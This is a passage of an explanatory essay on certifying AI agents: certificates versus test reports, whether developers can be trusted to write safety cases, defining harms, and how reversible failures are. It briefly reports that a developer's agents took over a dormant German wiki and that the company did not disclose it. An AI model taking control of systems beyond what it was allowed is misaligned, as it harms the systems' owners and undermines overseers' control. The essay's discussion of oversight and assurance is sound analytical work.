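Without certificates, buyers might rely on advertising or a large company's reputation, and a careful small developer would find it hard to show them that it is careful. The retailer might also have dismissed the employee to save money even without certification. In that case, certification would have cut the expected leaks from 20 to ten. A certifier can also make the precautions a condition of the certificate, so that the retailer would lose its certificate if it removed the employee.

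If the critics prevailed, the retailer would receive only a test report, which might read: "Five testers spent 200 hours on version 4.2 in March and found no disclosure. This does not establish that the agent is safe, and nobody should remove a safeguard because of it."

### Trust, specifications and repair

Disagreements about these options are often about whether developers can be trusted to argue for the safety of their own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected model behaviour and a plan to publish more. But The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that the company had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials also knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose the takeover. OpenAI said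 the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

A reader who finds that explanation inadequate will put less weight on a safety case that OpenAI writes, and more on tests by outsiders or proofs that anyone can check. But the developer knows the system best, so an outsider would struggle to write the case without its help. A workable compromise is to let the developer write the case and give the power to reject it to someone whose income doesn't depend on the developer. QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that calling an adviser independent isn't enough.

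Opinions also differ on whether anyone can write a usable specification of harm. "The database releases a record only to its owner" is precise enough to prove, but "The model doesn't manipulate people" is too vague, because reasonable judges would disagree about whether many conversations were manipulative. Supporters of proofs expect more harms to become definable as AI systems help to write specifications. Critics expect the gravest harms to remain the hardest to define, in which case certifiers would still need tests and judgement for them.

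Whether a failure can be reversed determines how much uncertainty is tolerable, and the answer may differ for each thing the agent does.

| Failure | Can engineers define it exactly? | Can the retailer undo it? | Reasonable basis for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong customer | Yes | Usually, at a cost | Limited use, with a cap on each refund |
| Delivery address wrongly changed | Yes | Until the parcel leaves | Limited use, with a delay and confirmation |
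| Stranger's record released by the database | Yes | No | Proof or thorough design review of the permission check |
| Address hinted at in conversation | Only partly | No | A safety case with strong independent tests, or no access to addresses |
| Bad advice on fixing a wardrobe to a wall | Only partly | Not if it falls on a child | Instructions written by people, which the agent may only quote |

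Some people don't trust the developers of the most capable models, can't define the harm, and expect a serious failure to be permanent. They have good reason to support Barnett and Thiergart's rule that development should stop until the developer can justify its assumptions. Someone who thinks an early failure would be small and repairable has more reason to approve a limited use and learn from it.
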